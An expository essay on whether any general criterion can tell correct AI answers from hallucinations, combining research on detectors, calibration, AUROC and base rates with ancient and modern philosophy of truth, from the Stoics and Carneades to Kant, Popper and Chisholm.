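# Whether reliable and unreliable AI outputs can be told apart by general criteria

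## What would a general criterion for reliable answers have to do?

A general criterion for reliable AI answers would be a feature that separates correct answers from incorrect ones in every subject, and that a person or a program could check without already knowing the right answer. Whether one exists has become a practical question because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce fluent text on almost any topic, and some of it is false. Researchers usually use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Philosophers argued about criteria for truth long before computers, and engineers have more recently built many programs meant to detect errors.

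*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The two answers differ by one letter. Both follow the notation biologists use for mutations, and they sound equally sure, so a reader who does not know the pharmacology has no reason to prefer either.

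Longer answers help people judge correctness less than one might expect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and rated how likely the answer was to be right. Roughly speaking, when one answer was right and another wrong, participants rated the right one higher 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers favoured the right one 75 to 78% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. Experts would presumably have done better, but largely because they knew the answers, and a general criterion is supposed to work without that knowledge.

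A useful general criterion has to meet three conditions. First, someone must be able to apply it without already knowing the answer. "Agrees with the facts" separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but checking it requires knowing the answer. Second, it must separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. "Is grammatical" is easy to check but fails this condition, because nearly everything a modern model writes is grammatical. Third, it must hold in domains (bodies of questions of one kind, such as case law, arithmetic or general knowledge) other than those it was developed in. A feature that works only for case law is useful there but is not a general criterion.

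Researchers call this last property transfer. To measure it, they fit a detector (a procedure that turns one or more features of an answer into a score or verdict) on one domain and run it unchanged on another. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) fits detectors on questions about scientists and tests them unchanged on 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. One detector, which tracks how the model's internal states respond to perturbation, ranked answers better on the new questions than on the old ones. So detectors can transfer, at least between domains made up of short factual questions about named things.

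### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a general criterion exists may mean any of three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

- The infallible-mark claim: some checkable feature belongs to all correct answers and to no incorrect ones.
- The fixed-indicator claim: some feature makes correctness more probable, and one version of it, with one threshold, works in new domains without adjustment.
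- The refitted-method claim: one method works everywhere, provided that someone refits it in each domain with local examples of right and wrong answers.

A checkable infallible mark would also be a fixed indicator, and a fixed indicator would trivially satisfy the refitted-method claim, since refitting could leave it unchanged. Neither implication holds in reverse. A single false answer that is confident and well-formed can show that a proposed mark is not infallible, even though the mark is still a useful indicator. A detector that fails in a new domain is evidence against the fixed-indicator claim but may not be evidence against the refitted-method claim.

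Published work disagrees on this, often without saying which claim is being tested. Farquhar and colleagues write that their method, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, needs no task-specific data and generalizes to new tasks. That is close to the fixed-indicator claim, although their headline scores measure ranking and do not test a single threshold across domains. They also say the method cannot guarantee truth, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it consistently. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) disputes that a detector built on one benchmark will work broadly. Its detector relied on particular units inside the model, did worse than chance in some new domains, and, according to the paper, needed new labels and retraining in each one. These results contradict the fixed-indicator claim for this detector, but not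 the refitted-method claim.

A method that is refitted to each domain needs labeled examples from that domain, and to label them somebody must already have a way of telling right answers from wrong ones there. The method then extends that existing check to more answers. This can save a great deal of work, but it falls well short of a criterion that could be applied to an unfamiliar subject without such a check.

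### One answer and a whole system

All three claims are about single answers. But people often use "reliability" to describe a system, meaning the share of its answers that are correct over a stated range of tasks and conditions.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (Miami Herald, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, shows that an overall accuracy rate does not identify which answers are wrong. At the Times's request, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches and judged 91% of Google's AI-written summaries accurate. One summary said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. A reader who knew the 91% figure would have had a fair idea of how likely the summary was to be right, but no way to tell that it was wrong. Repeating the same search seconds later may even produce a different answer. Google objected that the benchmark behind the test contains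 mistakes and does not resemble real searches. This is a serious objection to the 91% figure, but it would not have helped the reader judge the museum's date.

A rating also depends on which tasks are tested. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 6,000 questions from six domains, and models from three different laboratories each came top in at least one domain. Their index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 out of a possible 100 and 36% of its answers correct, ahead of two models that got 39% right but guessed more. Scores have since risen a lot. On the later leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra leads the index at 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. These scores help people choose a system, but they don't show which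 of its answers are reliable.

### Calibration and discrimination

To sort answers, each one needs a score of its own, and there are two quite different ways for a score to be good.

A system is calibrated if the answers it gives at each confidence level are right at that rate, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers, not of any single answer. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) gives the example of a model that named Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% confidence, as the winner of an award that went to Michio Sugeno. This error alone doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in 7 of every 100 answers given at 93%. Showing miscalibration would require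 a large collection of such answers.

Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure has an unwieldy name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win:

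AUROC = Pr(score of correct answer > score of incorrect answer) + ½ Pr(the two scores are equal)

A score that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1, and coin-flipping has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. The percentages for human readers and models in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were AUROC values.

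A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its correct and incorrect answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If it gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong, a reader can't use the confidence scores to identify which ones.

The opposite failure is also possible. If the model assigned 99% confidence to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, because every correct answer would rank above every wrong one. But the answers given 98% confidence would all be wrong, so anyone who believed that number would be misled every time.

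*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) contains a real example similar to the 80% model. It compares several methods, including a rule that accepts every answer as correct. Since 81% of the answers were correct, this rule has a precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) of 0.81. Its AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance, but it scores 0.89 on F1, a popular measure that combines precision with the share of correct answers accepted. The best-ranking method had an AUROC of 0.88 but a lower F1, 0.84. So when most answers are right, a rule that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can still score higher on F1 than a method that can.

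Researchers disagree about which property deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment than calibration. They argue that two models which are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its errors. This seems correct, but flagging errors requires discrimination, because a model that said "90%" every time would be calibrated and flag nothing. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put discrimination first for this reason. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) also prefers AUROC, because the numbers models state are often on the wrong scale even where their order is informative. Discrimination is the more basic property for separating right answers from wrong ones. Given labelled examples, someone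 can rescale a badly scaled score so that its "95%" becomes a "70%", but no rescaling that keeps the order will improve a poor ranking.

A criterion can have an AUROC well above chance and still leave a lot of overlap between correct and incorrect answers. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact percentages are specific to this simulation.

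A detector can also score well on average but poorly in a particular domain. The method with the AUROC of 0.88 got that figure mostly from SQuAD, a set of reading questions that supplied 10,541 of the answers. On the 164 answers from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it scored about 0.6. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested published detectors across six sources of questions and found that some transferred between sources and others did not. Even one that generally transferred scored between 0.38 and 0.41 on one source, DROP, whichever source it had been fitted on. The relation between score and correctness was reversed on DROP, so a fixed rule would have favored wrong answers.

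### The same detector in two domains

Even if a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers in every domain, the chance that a flagged answer is wrong will still vary. It depends on the base rate, the share of answers in the domain that are wrong. Take 1,000 answers from a domain where errors are rare and 1,000 from one where they are common.

| | 5% errors | 50% errors |
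|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Correct answers flagged | 190 | 100 |
| All flagged answers | 230 | 500 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 17% | 80% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.3% | 20% |

Most flags are false alarms in the low-error domain, but most are correct in the high-error domain. The last row shows a more serious problem with reading the verdict the same way in every domain, because an answer that passes the detector in the high-error domain is more likely to be wrong (20%) than one that fails it in the low-error domain (17%).

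The detector is four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a correct one, so a flag multiplies the odds of error by four. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, and even odds become 4 to 1. Even if the multiplier is the same in every domain, the probability that a flagged answer is wrong depends on how common errors are in that domain.

Real base rates differ by at least this much. *HalluScan* (2026) tested compact models and found 2.5% of answers wrong on multiple-choice commonsense questions and 93% wrong on TruthfulQA. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates of invented academic references from 26.6% in language technology and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. On the deliberately difficult questions in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a single model, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search, made errors in 25.7% of its coding responses, 44.8% of its legal claims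 and 85.6% of its medical claims. If the imaginary detector were applied to those three sets, its flags would be right about 58%, 76% and 96% of the time.

None of this affects AUROC, which always compares one correct answer with one incorrect answer, however rare either may be, but it does affect results at a fixed threshold. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a detector whose F1 at its default threshold was 0.763 overall and about 0.40 on text from two models with error rates near 10%. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the detector got worse at ranking answers. The imaginary detector's F1 for catching errors would fall from 0.80 to 0.44 if the base rate dropped from 50% to 10%. Mixing domains can also make a detector look better than it is. The *Grounding Probes* detector's AUROC was 0.894 on pooled data but 0.859 when averaged task by task, because pooling rewards a detector for scoring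 error-prone kinds of task as riskier. *Grounding Probes* concludes that anyone whose base rate differs must set a new threshold. Setting one well requires an estimate of the local error rate, so somebody has to check a sample of local answers by other means.

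## Is there any general mark of truth?

The claim that correct answers carry an infallible mark is much older than AI. Philosophers in Athens debated a version of it for about two centuries, and Immanuel Kant and Karl Popper later argued, on different grounds, that no such mark could exist. They were all writing about human perceptions, judgments and theories, but their arguments apply fairly easily to AI answers because they depend more on how a statement relates to the facts than on who makes it.

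### The Stoics and the false twin

The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BC, thought that some impressions guarantee their own truth. An impression is the way something seems to a person, as when it looks to you as if your brother is in the doorway. They called an impression "cognitive" if it comes from what is, matches it exactly, and is of a kind that could not have come from what is not. Someone who accepted only cognitive impressions would never make a mistake.

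Most of the evidence for the dispute comes from Cicero's *Academica* and from *Against the Logicians* by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote about two centuries after Cicero. In Cicero's telling, Zeno added the last condition because Arcesilaus, the head of Plato's Academy, asked what would happen if a false impression could be exactly like a true one. Arcesilaus agreed that the condition was needed but denied that any impression could meet it. His successors in the Academy argued roughly as follows:

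1. Some impressions are false.
2. A false impression cannot give knowledge.
3. If two impressions do not differ at all, it cannot be that one gives knowledge and the other does not.
4. For every true impression, there could be a false one that does not differ from it.
5. So no impression gives knowledge.

Cicero says that everyone accepted premises 2 and 3, that only Epicurus denied that any impressions are false, and that the whole dispute was about the false twins. The Academics' examples were eggs, wax stamped by the same ring, and human twins. If you see Publius Servilius and take him for his twin brother Quintus, your false impression has everything that a true impression of Quintus would have had. The two names for sotorasib's target are a modern example, and a wrong answer that a model repeats confidently every time is perhaps a better one.

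The Stoics replied that no two things are exactly alike, not even two hairs or two grains of wheat, and that training lets people see the differences. A mother can tell her twins apart when strangers can't. Poultry keepers on the island of Delos could supposedly look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. When even a trained person can't tell two things apart, they said, the wise person withholds judgment.

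This reply has some force, because whether two things are indistinguishable depends on who is trying to distinguish them. Most people's inability to tell two eggs apart does not show that nobody can. But the reply doesn't establish a general mark of truth. The keepers presumably learned their skill by seeing many eggs whose hens they already knew, and it would have been useless for telling twins apart. In modern terms, they had a detector fitted on local labeled examples. Their skill with eggs also isn't evidence that a trained observer is never wrong, which the Stoics needed.

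Premise 3 also has a weakness. Two impressions may feel exactly the same but have different causes, one coming from Quintus and the other from Publius. One could argue that this difference matters for knowledge even if the person having the impressions can't detect it. That may well defend the possibility of knowledge, but it doesn't provide a criterion, because a criterion has to be something somebody can check.

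### Carneades' graded standard

The Stoics objected that people who never accept any impression as true could not act. Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BC, answered with a fallible standard that comes in grades. Sextus describes three grades.

- A persuasive impression appears true, and strongly so.
- An uncontradicted impression is persuasive, and none of the impressions that accompany it counts against it. Someone who thinks he sees Socrates also takes in the man's build, his way of talking and his cloak, and they all fit.
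- A tested impression has also passed an examination of the conditions under which it arose, such as whether the observer's eyes are healthy, the air is clear and the object is close enough.

Sextus illustrates testing with a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room and takes it for a snake. He jumps over it, turns back and finds that it isn't moving. This makes him doubt that it's a snake, but snakes also lie still when they are numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick before making up his mind. The right amount of testing depends on the stakes and the time available. A man fleeing from enemies who thinks he sees an ambush in a ditch should not stop to investigate.

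Carneades did not claim that any grade guarantees truth. Even the check against other impressions can reject something true. In one version of the Greek legend, Menelaus had left a phantom of Helen on his ship, believing it was his wife, so he did not believe his eyes when he met the real Helen on land. According to Sextus, though, an occasional false impression should not make people distrust a kind of impression that is usually true. Carneades' followers disagreed about whether he held this view or only used it against the Stoics. Either way, the standard consists of indicators of truth, and some tests in the highest grade concern how an impression was produced rather than what it is an impression of.

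### Kant's argument from content

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787; A58–59/B82–83), Kant takes for granted that truth is the agreement of a cognition, roughly a judgment, with its object. But he calls it absurd to ask for a "general and sure criterion" of the truth of every cognition. He compares someone who asks for one and someone who tries to answer to a man milking a he-goat while another holds a sieve underneath.

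Sher (2017), in *Lessons on Truth from Kant*, sets the argument out in steps, which in plainer words are:

1. A judgment is true if it agrees with the particular object it is about.
2. A general criterion would hold for all judgments, whatever their objects.
3. Such a criterion would therefore ignore the content of judgments, meaning their relation to their particular objects.
4. But whether a judgment is true depends on exactly that content.
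5. So no criterion can be both general and sufficient for truth.

Sher quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Penguins waddle" is true because penguins waddle, and "snow is white" is true because snow is white. Finding out about penguins has almost nothing in common with finding out about snow, so it is hard to see what single test could establish both claims.

The argument's weak point is the step from "holds for all judgments" to "ignores their content". A rule can apply to everything of a certain kind and still give results that depend on what each thing is. Long multiplication works for any two whole numbers, but its result depends on which numbers they are. Similarly, a program could check claims about drugs by looking up each drug in a database and comparing the claim with the entry.

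Kant could reply that a lookup is not a mark of truth, because it consults the object, or at least a record of it. I think that is right, but it means his argument rules out only features that stay the same whatever an answer is about, such as good grammar or a confident tone, and not procedures such as lookups. The probability a language model assigns to its own answer is harder to classify. It is a single number available for any answer, but the model computes it from the whole question and the whole answer. Kant's argument alone can't show that this probability fails as a criterion, and experiments have to settle how good it is.

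Kant does keep one general criterion, consistency with the laws of logic, but it is negative and purely formal. A judgment that contradicts itself is false, but one that does not may still be false. The wrong date for the Bob Marley museum contains no contradiction, so logic alone would not expose it. If a model gives 1986 in one run and 1987 in another, logic shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which. In *Reason in the Structure of the Self*, Piper reads Kant as holding that a coherence theory of truth can't supply a sufficient criterion either.

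Piper reads the passage as expressing Kant's misgivings about defining truth as agreement with the object, since that definition yields no general criterion. Sher thinks Kant accepts the definition and rejects only the demand for a criterion. Kant says that the definition is granted, which seems to support Sher's reading.

Sher reads Kant's argument as refuting what she calls a criterial theory of truth, one that by itself determines for every judgment whether it is true. Deflationists such as Paul Horwich think that trivialities like "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" capture the whole concept of truth, leaving nothing substantive to say about it in general. Sher replies that a theory can be general and informative without providing a test for individual cases, and gives Kant's own theory of knowledge as her example. Similarly, a good general explanation of why AI models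 make mistakes would be worth having even if no one could use it to tell which of two answers was wrong.

### Popper, Tarski and the limits of proof

Popper starts by distinguishing being true from being recognizable as true. His account of being true comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who wanted to make precise the old idea that truth is correspondence with the facts. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), Tarski considers formulations such as "a sentence is true if it designates an existing state of affairs" and finds none of them clear enough. The "criterion" he offers is a test for definitions of truth, not for individual sentences.

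In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper explains Tarski's account of truth with the example that the German sentence "Gras ist grün" corresponds to the facts if, and only if, grass is green. Someone who had never seen grass could fully understand and accept this and still not know whether the German sentence was true. Knowing what truth is therefore doesn't provide a way to find out which statements are true.

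Popper then argues that no general way of finding it exists. With one step filled in, the argument is:

1. A general criterion of truth would be a method that settles, in a finite number of steps, whether any given statement is true.
2. A language rich enough for science contains the statements of arithmetic.
3. No method settles, in a finite number of steps, the truth of every statement of arithmetic.
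4. So there is no general criterion of truth for such a language.

The definition in premise 1 comes from Popper's reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Ayer Nay Sayer* (McEvoy, 2012), a mailing-list post, quotes the reply at length. For premise 3, Popper cites the work of Kurt Gödel and Tarski but doesn't separate two results that people often confuse.

Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that a language containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose it had a formula, True(x), that held of exactly its true sentences, with each sentence coded as a number. A technique of Gödel's would then produce a sentence L equivalent to "L is not True". If L were true, the formula would hold of it, so L would be false. If L were false, the formula would not hold of it, so L would be true. Both cases are contradictory, so the formula can't exist. But a richer language can define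 truth for the poorer one, so the theorem by itself restricts what a language can express without limiting what anyone can find out.

Popper needs undecidability, the result that no program can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true. This follows from Tarski's theorem and the fact that arithmetic can express whatever a program can decide. If a program could sort the true sentences from the false ones, some formula of arithmetic would describe its verdicts and so define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Undecidability does not imply undefinability, however, because a formula of arithmetic can define "provable from the standard axioms" even though no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is provable.

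Undecidability also affects consistency, the criterion that Kant kept. A program that searches for contradictions in a set of statements in ordinary predicate logic will eventually find one if it is there, but no program can always confirm that there is none. So there is no general method of checking consistency, even though it is necessary for truth.

In his reply to Ayer, Popper claims too much when he says that the argument covers "any but the most trivial languages". Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a decision method, and Tarski found one for elementary geometry, which is not trivial. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite list of questions. For any such list, there is a program that gives all the right verdicts by looking them up in a table, though someone has to supply the answers.

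The theorem still allows a mark that only true statements have, even if some true statements lack it. Popper stresses that people can prove many statements to be true. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are sound, any statement with a correct proof is true, and a program can check the proof without knowing whether the statement is true. A correct proof is therefore an infallible mark of truth in mathematics. It falls short of the infallible-mark claim because, for any set of axioms that a program can list, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms, and because a mathematical proof cannot establish facts such as the opening date of a museum.

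For statements outside mathematics, Popper relies on the much shorter argument that a general criterion of truth would make us potentially omniscient, which we are not. In the sotorasib example, someone who knew no pharmacology could use an infallible mark to find the answer, by listing all the possible mutations and keeping the one that had the mark. With a perfect detector, we could therefore answer any question whose possible answers we could list. The argument shows how strong the claim of an infallible mark is, but it is less impressive as a proof, since anyone who believed in the mark would presumably deny that such knowledge was out of reach.

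Popper's exchange with Ayer supplies a better argument, at least for scientific theories. Ayer had argued that if people can recognize the truth of simple observation reports, they have a general criterion of empirical truth after all, because a theory is true exactly when no such report contradicts it. As McEvoy quotes him, Popper makes two objections:

- The reports needed to establish a theory would have to cover every possible test of it, anywhere in the universe, past, present and future. Nobody could collect them all.
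- Even a theory without any counterexample may be false. Einstein's special theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's interpretation of it contradict each other, since Lorentz supposed that something is absolutely at rest, but they have the same observable consequences. At most one of them can be true.

Both objections are strong against universal theories, but many of the questions people ask chatbots are about single facts. A dated newspaper report of the opening ceremony would settle the year of the Marley museum to most people's satisfaction, without requiring an infinite set of observations. Popper would say that even this is not proof, because he held that logic never forces anyone to accept an observation report. He compared accepting one to a jury's verdict, which can be reasonable without following from the evidence. For single facts, then, his case rests on ordinary human fallibility,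 and the theorems about arithmetic add little to it.

### Do the arguments reach statistical indicators?

An indicator only has to make correctness more probable, so it can be useful even if, as the Academics argued, false twins are always possible. Its usefulness depends on how common they are. Suppose 75% of a model's answers in some domain are right, and 1,000 of those answers share some feature. If 950 of the 1,000 are right, and nothing anyone can inspect separates them from the other 50, then each of the 950 has a false twin. An answer with the feature is still 95% likely to be right, compared with 75% for the model's answers in that domain overall.

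Facts about how an answer was produced can distinguish even answers with identical wording. Suppose a company records whether its model looked up each answer in a database or gave it from memory, and finds that 95% of the first group and 75% of the second are right. A looked-up answer then deserves more trust than an identically worded one from memory. A Delian farmer could similarly write the hen's name on each egg as she laid it, rather than having to tell the eggs apart by sight. But the company's record does not show which of the looked-up answers are wrong.

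Popper seems at first to oppose this approach. In his lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, he says that a claim's origins have little bearing on its truth. In his example, someone doubts a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is returning to London early. The sensible response is to phone a friend in the Prime Minister's office rather than trace where the newspaper got the story. Popper wants to ask how we can detect and eliminate error instead of which sources are best.

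But his target is the idea that some source has such authority that any claim from it must be true. He thinks that every source leads people into error at times, but some could still do so more often than others. He grants that reasonable people might accept "I read it in *The Times*" for a claim like this one, and that certain papers in the *Physical Review* have more authority on a problem in physics than a newspaper article about it. He also makes an exception for history, where testing a claim usually means examining its sources. His advice to test the claim itself is good for someone who has one doubtful answer and can easily check it, but someone with 10,000 answers and time to check 50 has to choose which ones to check. A record of how each answer was produced would help with that choice.

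Popper also thinks there are general signs of error but none of truth. Inconsistency establishes that something is false, which is Kant's negative criterion again, and obscurity or confusion may indicate a mistake. But clarity does not establish truth. Popper's counterexample is Descartes, who built his physics on ideas he found clear and distinct, and whose physics was wrong.

Undecidability rules out a program that is right about every sentence of arithmetic, but it does not rule out one that is right about most of the sentences people ask about. A program can also search for a proof or disproof for an hour and give up if it finds neither. If its axioms are true and its rules are sound, it will never give a wrong verdict, although it will often give none.

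Of the three arguments, Kant's comes closest to being a problem for indicators. A record showing only that an answer was "looked up in a database" contains nothing about the answer's subject. Such a record can still correlate with truth, but the correlation depends on the model, the database and the kind of question, and any of these can change. The 95% figure might hold for drug targets but be far off for case law. This is a reason not to assume that a fixed indicator will work across domains, though it doesn't prove that none can.

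It also means that someone has to establish the 95% figure by checking a set of answers in some other way. Carneades' standard has the same gap, because nobody can say that persuasive impressions are mostly true without some way of counting the true ones. Sextus argued from this kind of dependence that all criteria are circular, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took up the argument again in the twentieth century.

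## Which comes first, the criterion or the cases?

Sextus's argument starts from disagreement. In the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* he mentions a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close up. Two observers who disagree about such a thing can't settle it by appealing to their own impressions, because each of them is a party to the dispute. They need a criterion, and somebody then has to show that the criterion is a good one. Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, collects the passages in which Sextus objects to every way of doing this:

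- They can simply assume the criterion, but then they have given no reason to accept it.
- They can support it with another criterion, but that one needs support too, and so on without end.
- They can prove it, but they need a criterion to tell a good proof from a bad one, so the proof and the criterion each depend on the other.

Montaigne revived the puzzle in the sixteenth century and compared it to being on a wheel. Philosophers now call it the problem of the criterion. Most know it from Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), a reprint of a lecture he published in 1973.

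Chisholm borrows an example from Descartes. Someone with a pile of apples can sort the good from the bad because good apples look, feel and taste different from bad ones. Someone who wants to sort beliefs needs a method, and methods can be good or bad too. The obvious way to test a method is to check whether the beliefs it keeps are good, which requires already being able to tell good beliefs from bad.

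Chisholm puts the difficulty as two questions: (A) "What do we know?" and (B) "How are we to decide whether we ..." It seems that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* points out, Chisholm moves between this version and one about which appearances are true. The version about truth is the relevant one for AI answers. Question A becomes "Which of these answers are right?" and question B becomes "What distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones?"

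### Methodism, particularism and scepticism

The sceptic concludes that neither question has an answer. Chisholm thinks there are two other positions, and he had to invent names for them.

A methodist starts with an answer to B and uses it to answer A. Chisholm's example is John Locke, who held that a belief is credible only if it comes from sense experience. Chisholm objects that this criterion is very broad and also arbitrary, since Locke never explained how he arrived at it. He also objects that it rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. David Hume applied the criterion more strictly, and on Chisholm's reading this left him able to know only that certain sensations exist, and nothing about trees, houses or other people.

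A particularist answers question A first. The English philosopher G. E. Moore would hold up his hand and say that he knew it was a hand, and that any theory implying otherwise must be wrong. Chisholm sides with Moore and proposes to collect clear cases of knowledge and fit criteria to them, much as Aristotle formulated his rules for the syllogism. One such criterion, which he takes from St. Augustine, is to trust the senses unless something about the occasion gives a reason for doubt, such as a memory of having been drugged. Under his first attempt at a principle for memory, it is beyond reasonable doubt that something happened if a person clearly seems to remember it. Chisholm immediately says that this is too permissive and needs further conditions. A particularist expects this kind of correction, because criteria are judged by how well they fit the cases.

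According to Chisholm, each position begs the question, meaning that it assumes something its opponents deny. The methodist assumes that some criterion is correct, and the particularist assumes that some judgements about cases are correct. The sceptic makes two assumptions: that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and that, if so, neither has an answer at all. Particularists and methodists both reject the first assumption.

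If all three positions beg the question, particularists need some other reason to prefer their view. Chisholm's lecture offers little more than the remark that "we do know many things, after all", which particularists already assume. The philosopher Robert Amico complained in 1988 that this gives no independent reason to reject the alternatives. In his reply, Chisholm agreed that the problem has no solution, but said that particularism at least lets people work out a reasonable account of knowledge. He was also willing to consider a better version of methodism if anyone found one.

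Chisholm argues more persuasively against Hume than for his own position. If a rule for judging AI answers rejected "Paris is the capital of France", nearly everyone would drop the rule, including people who had found it very plausible. But judgments that seem obvious can also be wrong. A thirteenth-century list of obvious truths would probably have included the claim that the earth stands still. Talvinen (2009), in *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, makes this objection to particularism, quoting the philosopher Paul Moser's observation that common-sense judgments sometimes come from biased training and conflict with the best available evidence. Talvinen concludes that particularism and methodism are both arbitrary and dogmatic.

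### Objections to Chisholm's three options

Amico went on to argue that there is no real problem. Once people understand that a task is impossible, as squaring the circle is, they stop wondering how to do it, and he thought that answering Chisholm's questions to the sceptic's satisfaction was impossible in the same way. Sharon Ryan replied that this sounds like admitting that the sceptic was right, and she seems correct. Amico answered that the sceptic can't justify scepticism to the other parties either, but that still leaves everyone without a way to justify a criterion. Talvinen adds that very few people are convinced that they can square a circle, whereas nearly everyone is convinced that they know things, which is a much harder conviction to abandon.

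Andrew Cling argued that the problem arises even without a sceptic to satisfy, because people hold several beliefs about knowledge that are each plausible but can't all be true. He also denied that there are only three responses. In 1994 he counted eight non-sceptical ones, and he defended one in which cases and criteria support each other.

Whether they can do that depends on what "before" means. If people must finish answering A before they start on B, and finish B before they start on A, they can answer neither. But if the claim is only that cases and criteria depend on each other for support, the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow. Two playing cards can hold each other up when neither would stand alone. Talvinen points out that the sceptic therefore needs the stronger premise that support must run in only one direction, and he finds no good reason to accept it. He is a sceptic himself,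 but he thinks Sextus's version is a better argument for scepticism than Chisholm's.

Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that methodism and particularism are the same view. If a methodist claims to know that her method is correct, she starts from a claim to know something, as a particularist does. If she doesn't, her choice of method is arbitrary, and she is a kind of sceptic because she can't claim to know her own starting point.

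Pickavance argues that a claim can be turned into a method and a method into a claim, which answers the obvious objection that a method isn't a claim. Moore's claim to know that he has hands becomes the method of rejecting any argument that he doesn't know it. Locke's method becomes the claim that only beliefs derived from experience are knowledge. Rephrasing doesn't seem to change either man's position. Pickavance also tries several definitions meant to separate particular claims from general ones, and finds that each misclassifies obvious examples. Particularists can also start with general claims, such as the law of non-contradiction.

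Pickavance's argument shows that there is no sharp line between starting from cases and starting from a criterion, but a difference of degree is enough for most practical purposes. Suppose experts mark 500 of a model's answers as right or wrong. Pickavance's conversion turns this list into a method: call these answers right and those wrong. But the method doesn't cover answer 501, while the rule "trust what the model repeats" covers every answer the model will ever produce. A mistake in that rule may therefore lead to bad verdicts everywhere, whereas a mistake in one of the experts' verdicts leaves the other 499 unaffected.

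### Adjusting cases and criteria together

Thomas Kelly, whose account Pickavance criticises, treats methodism and particularism as the two ends of a spectrum. At the particularist end, particular judgments always override general principles when the two conflict, and at the methodist end the principles always override the judgments. Between the ends lie versions of reflective equilibrium, a method best known from the political philosopher John Rawls. Someone who uses it starts with both judgments and principles and resolves each conflict by giving up whichever seems less credible, until everything that remains fits together.

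A team might believe that a particular answer is right and that answers with invented references are wrong. If the answer turns out to contain an invented reference, the team could decide that the answer is wrong after all, or that the principle was too crude, because a true statement can come with a bad reference. Sensible people already do something close to this, and it allows for mistakes in both the cases and the criteria.

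Talvinen makes three objections to reflective equilibrium. First, coherence doesn't guarantee truth, because a set of statements and the set of their denials can each be consistent, though both sets can't be true. He also thinks the method is circular, since the judgments and principles justify the final system and the system justifies them. Finally, he asks how anyone could tell that they had reached equilibrium, because that would seem to require another criterion.

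Defenders have replied to the first two objections. Noah Lemos says that coherence is only one of several things that count in favour of a set of beliefs, so not all coherent sets are equally good. Nicholas Rescher adds practical success, since people who act on badly wrong beliefs tend to find out. Talvinen considers it dogmatic to assume that success indicates truth. That complaint is fair if the aim is to refute a sceptic about everything, but in most ordinary uses of the method, some beliefs are tested by what happens when people act on them. A team that decides a broken program is correct will discover its mistake when it runs the program, though there is no comparably quick test for beliefs about medieval history.

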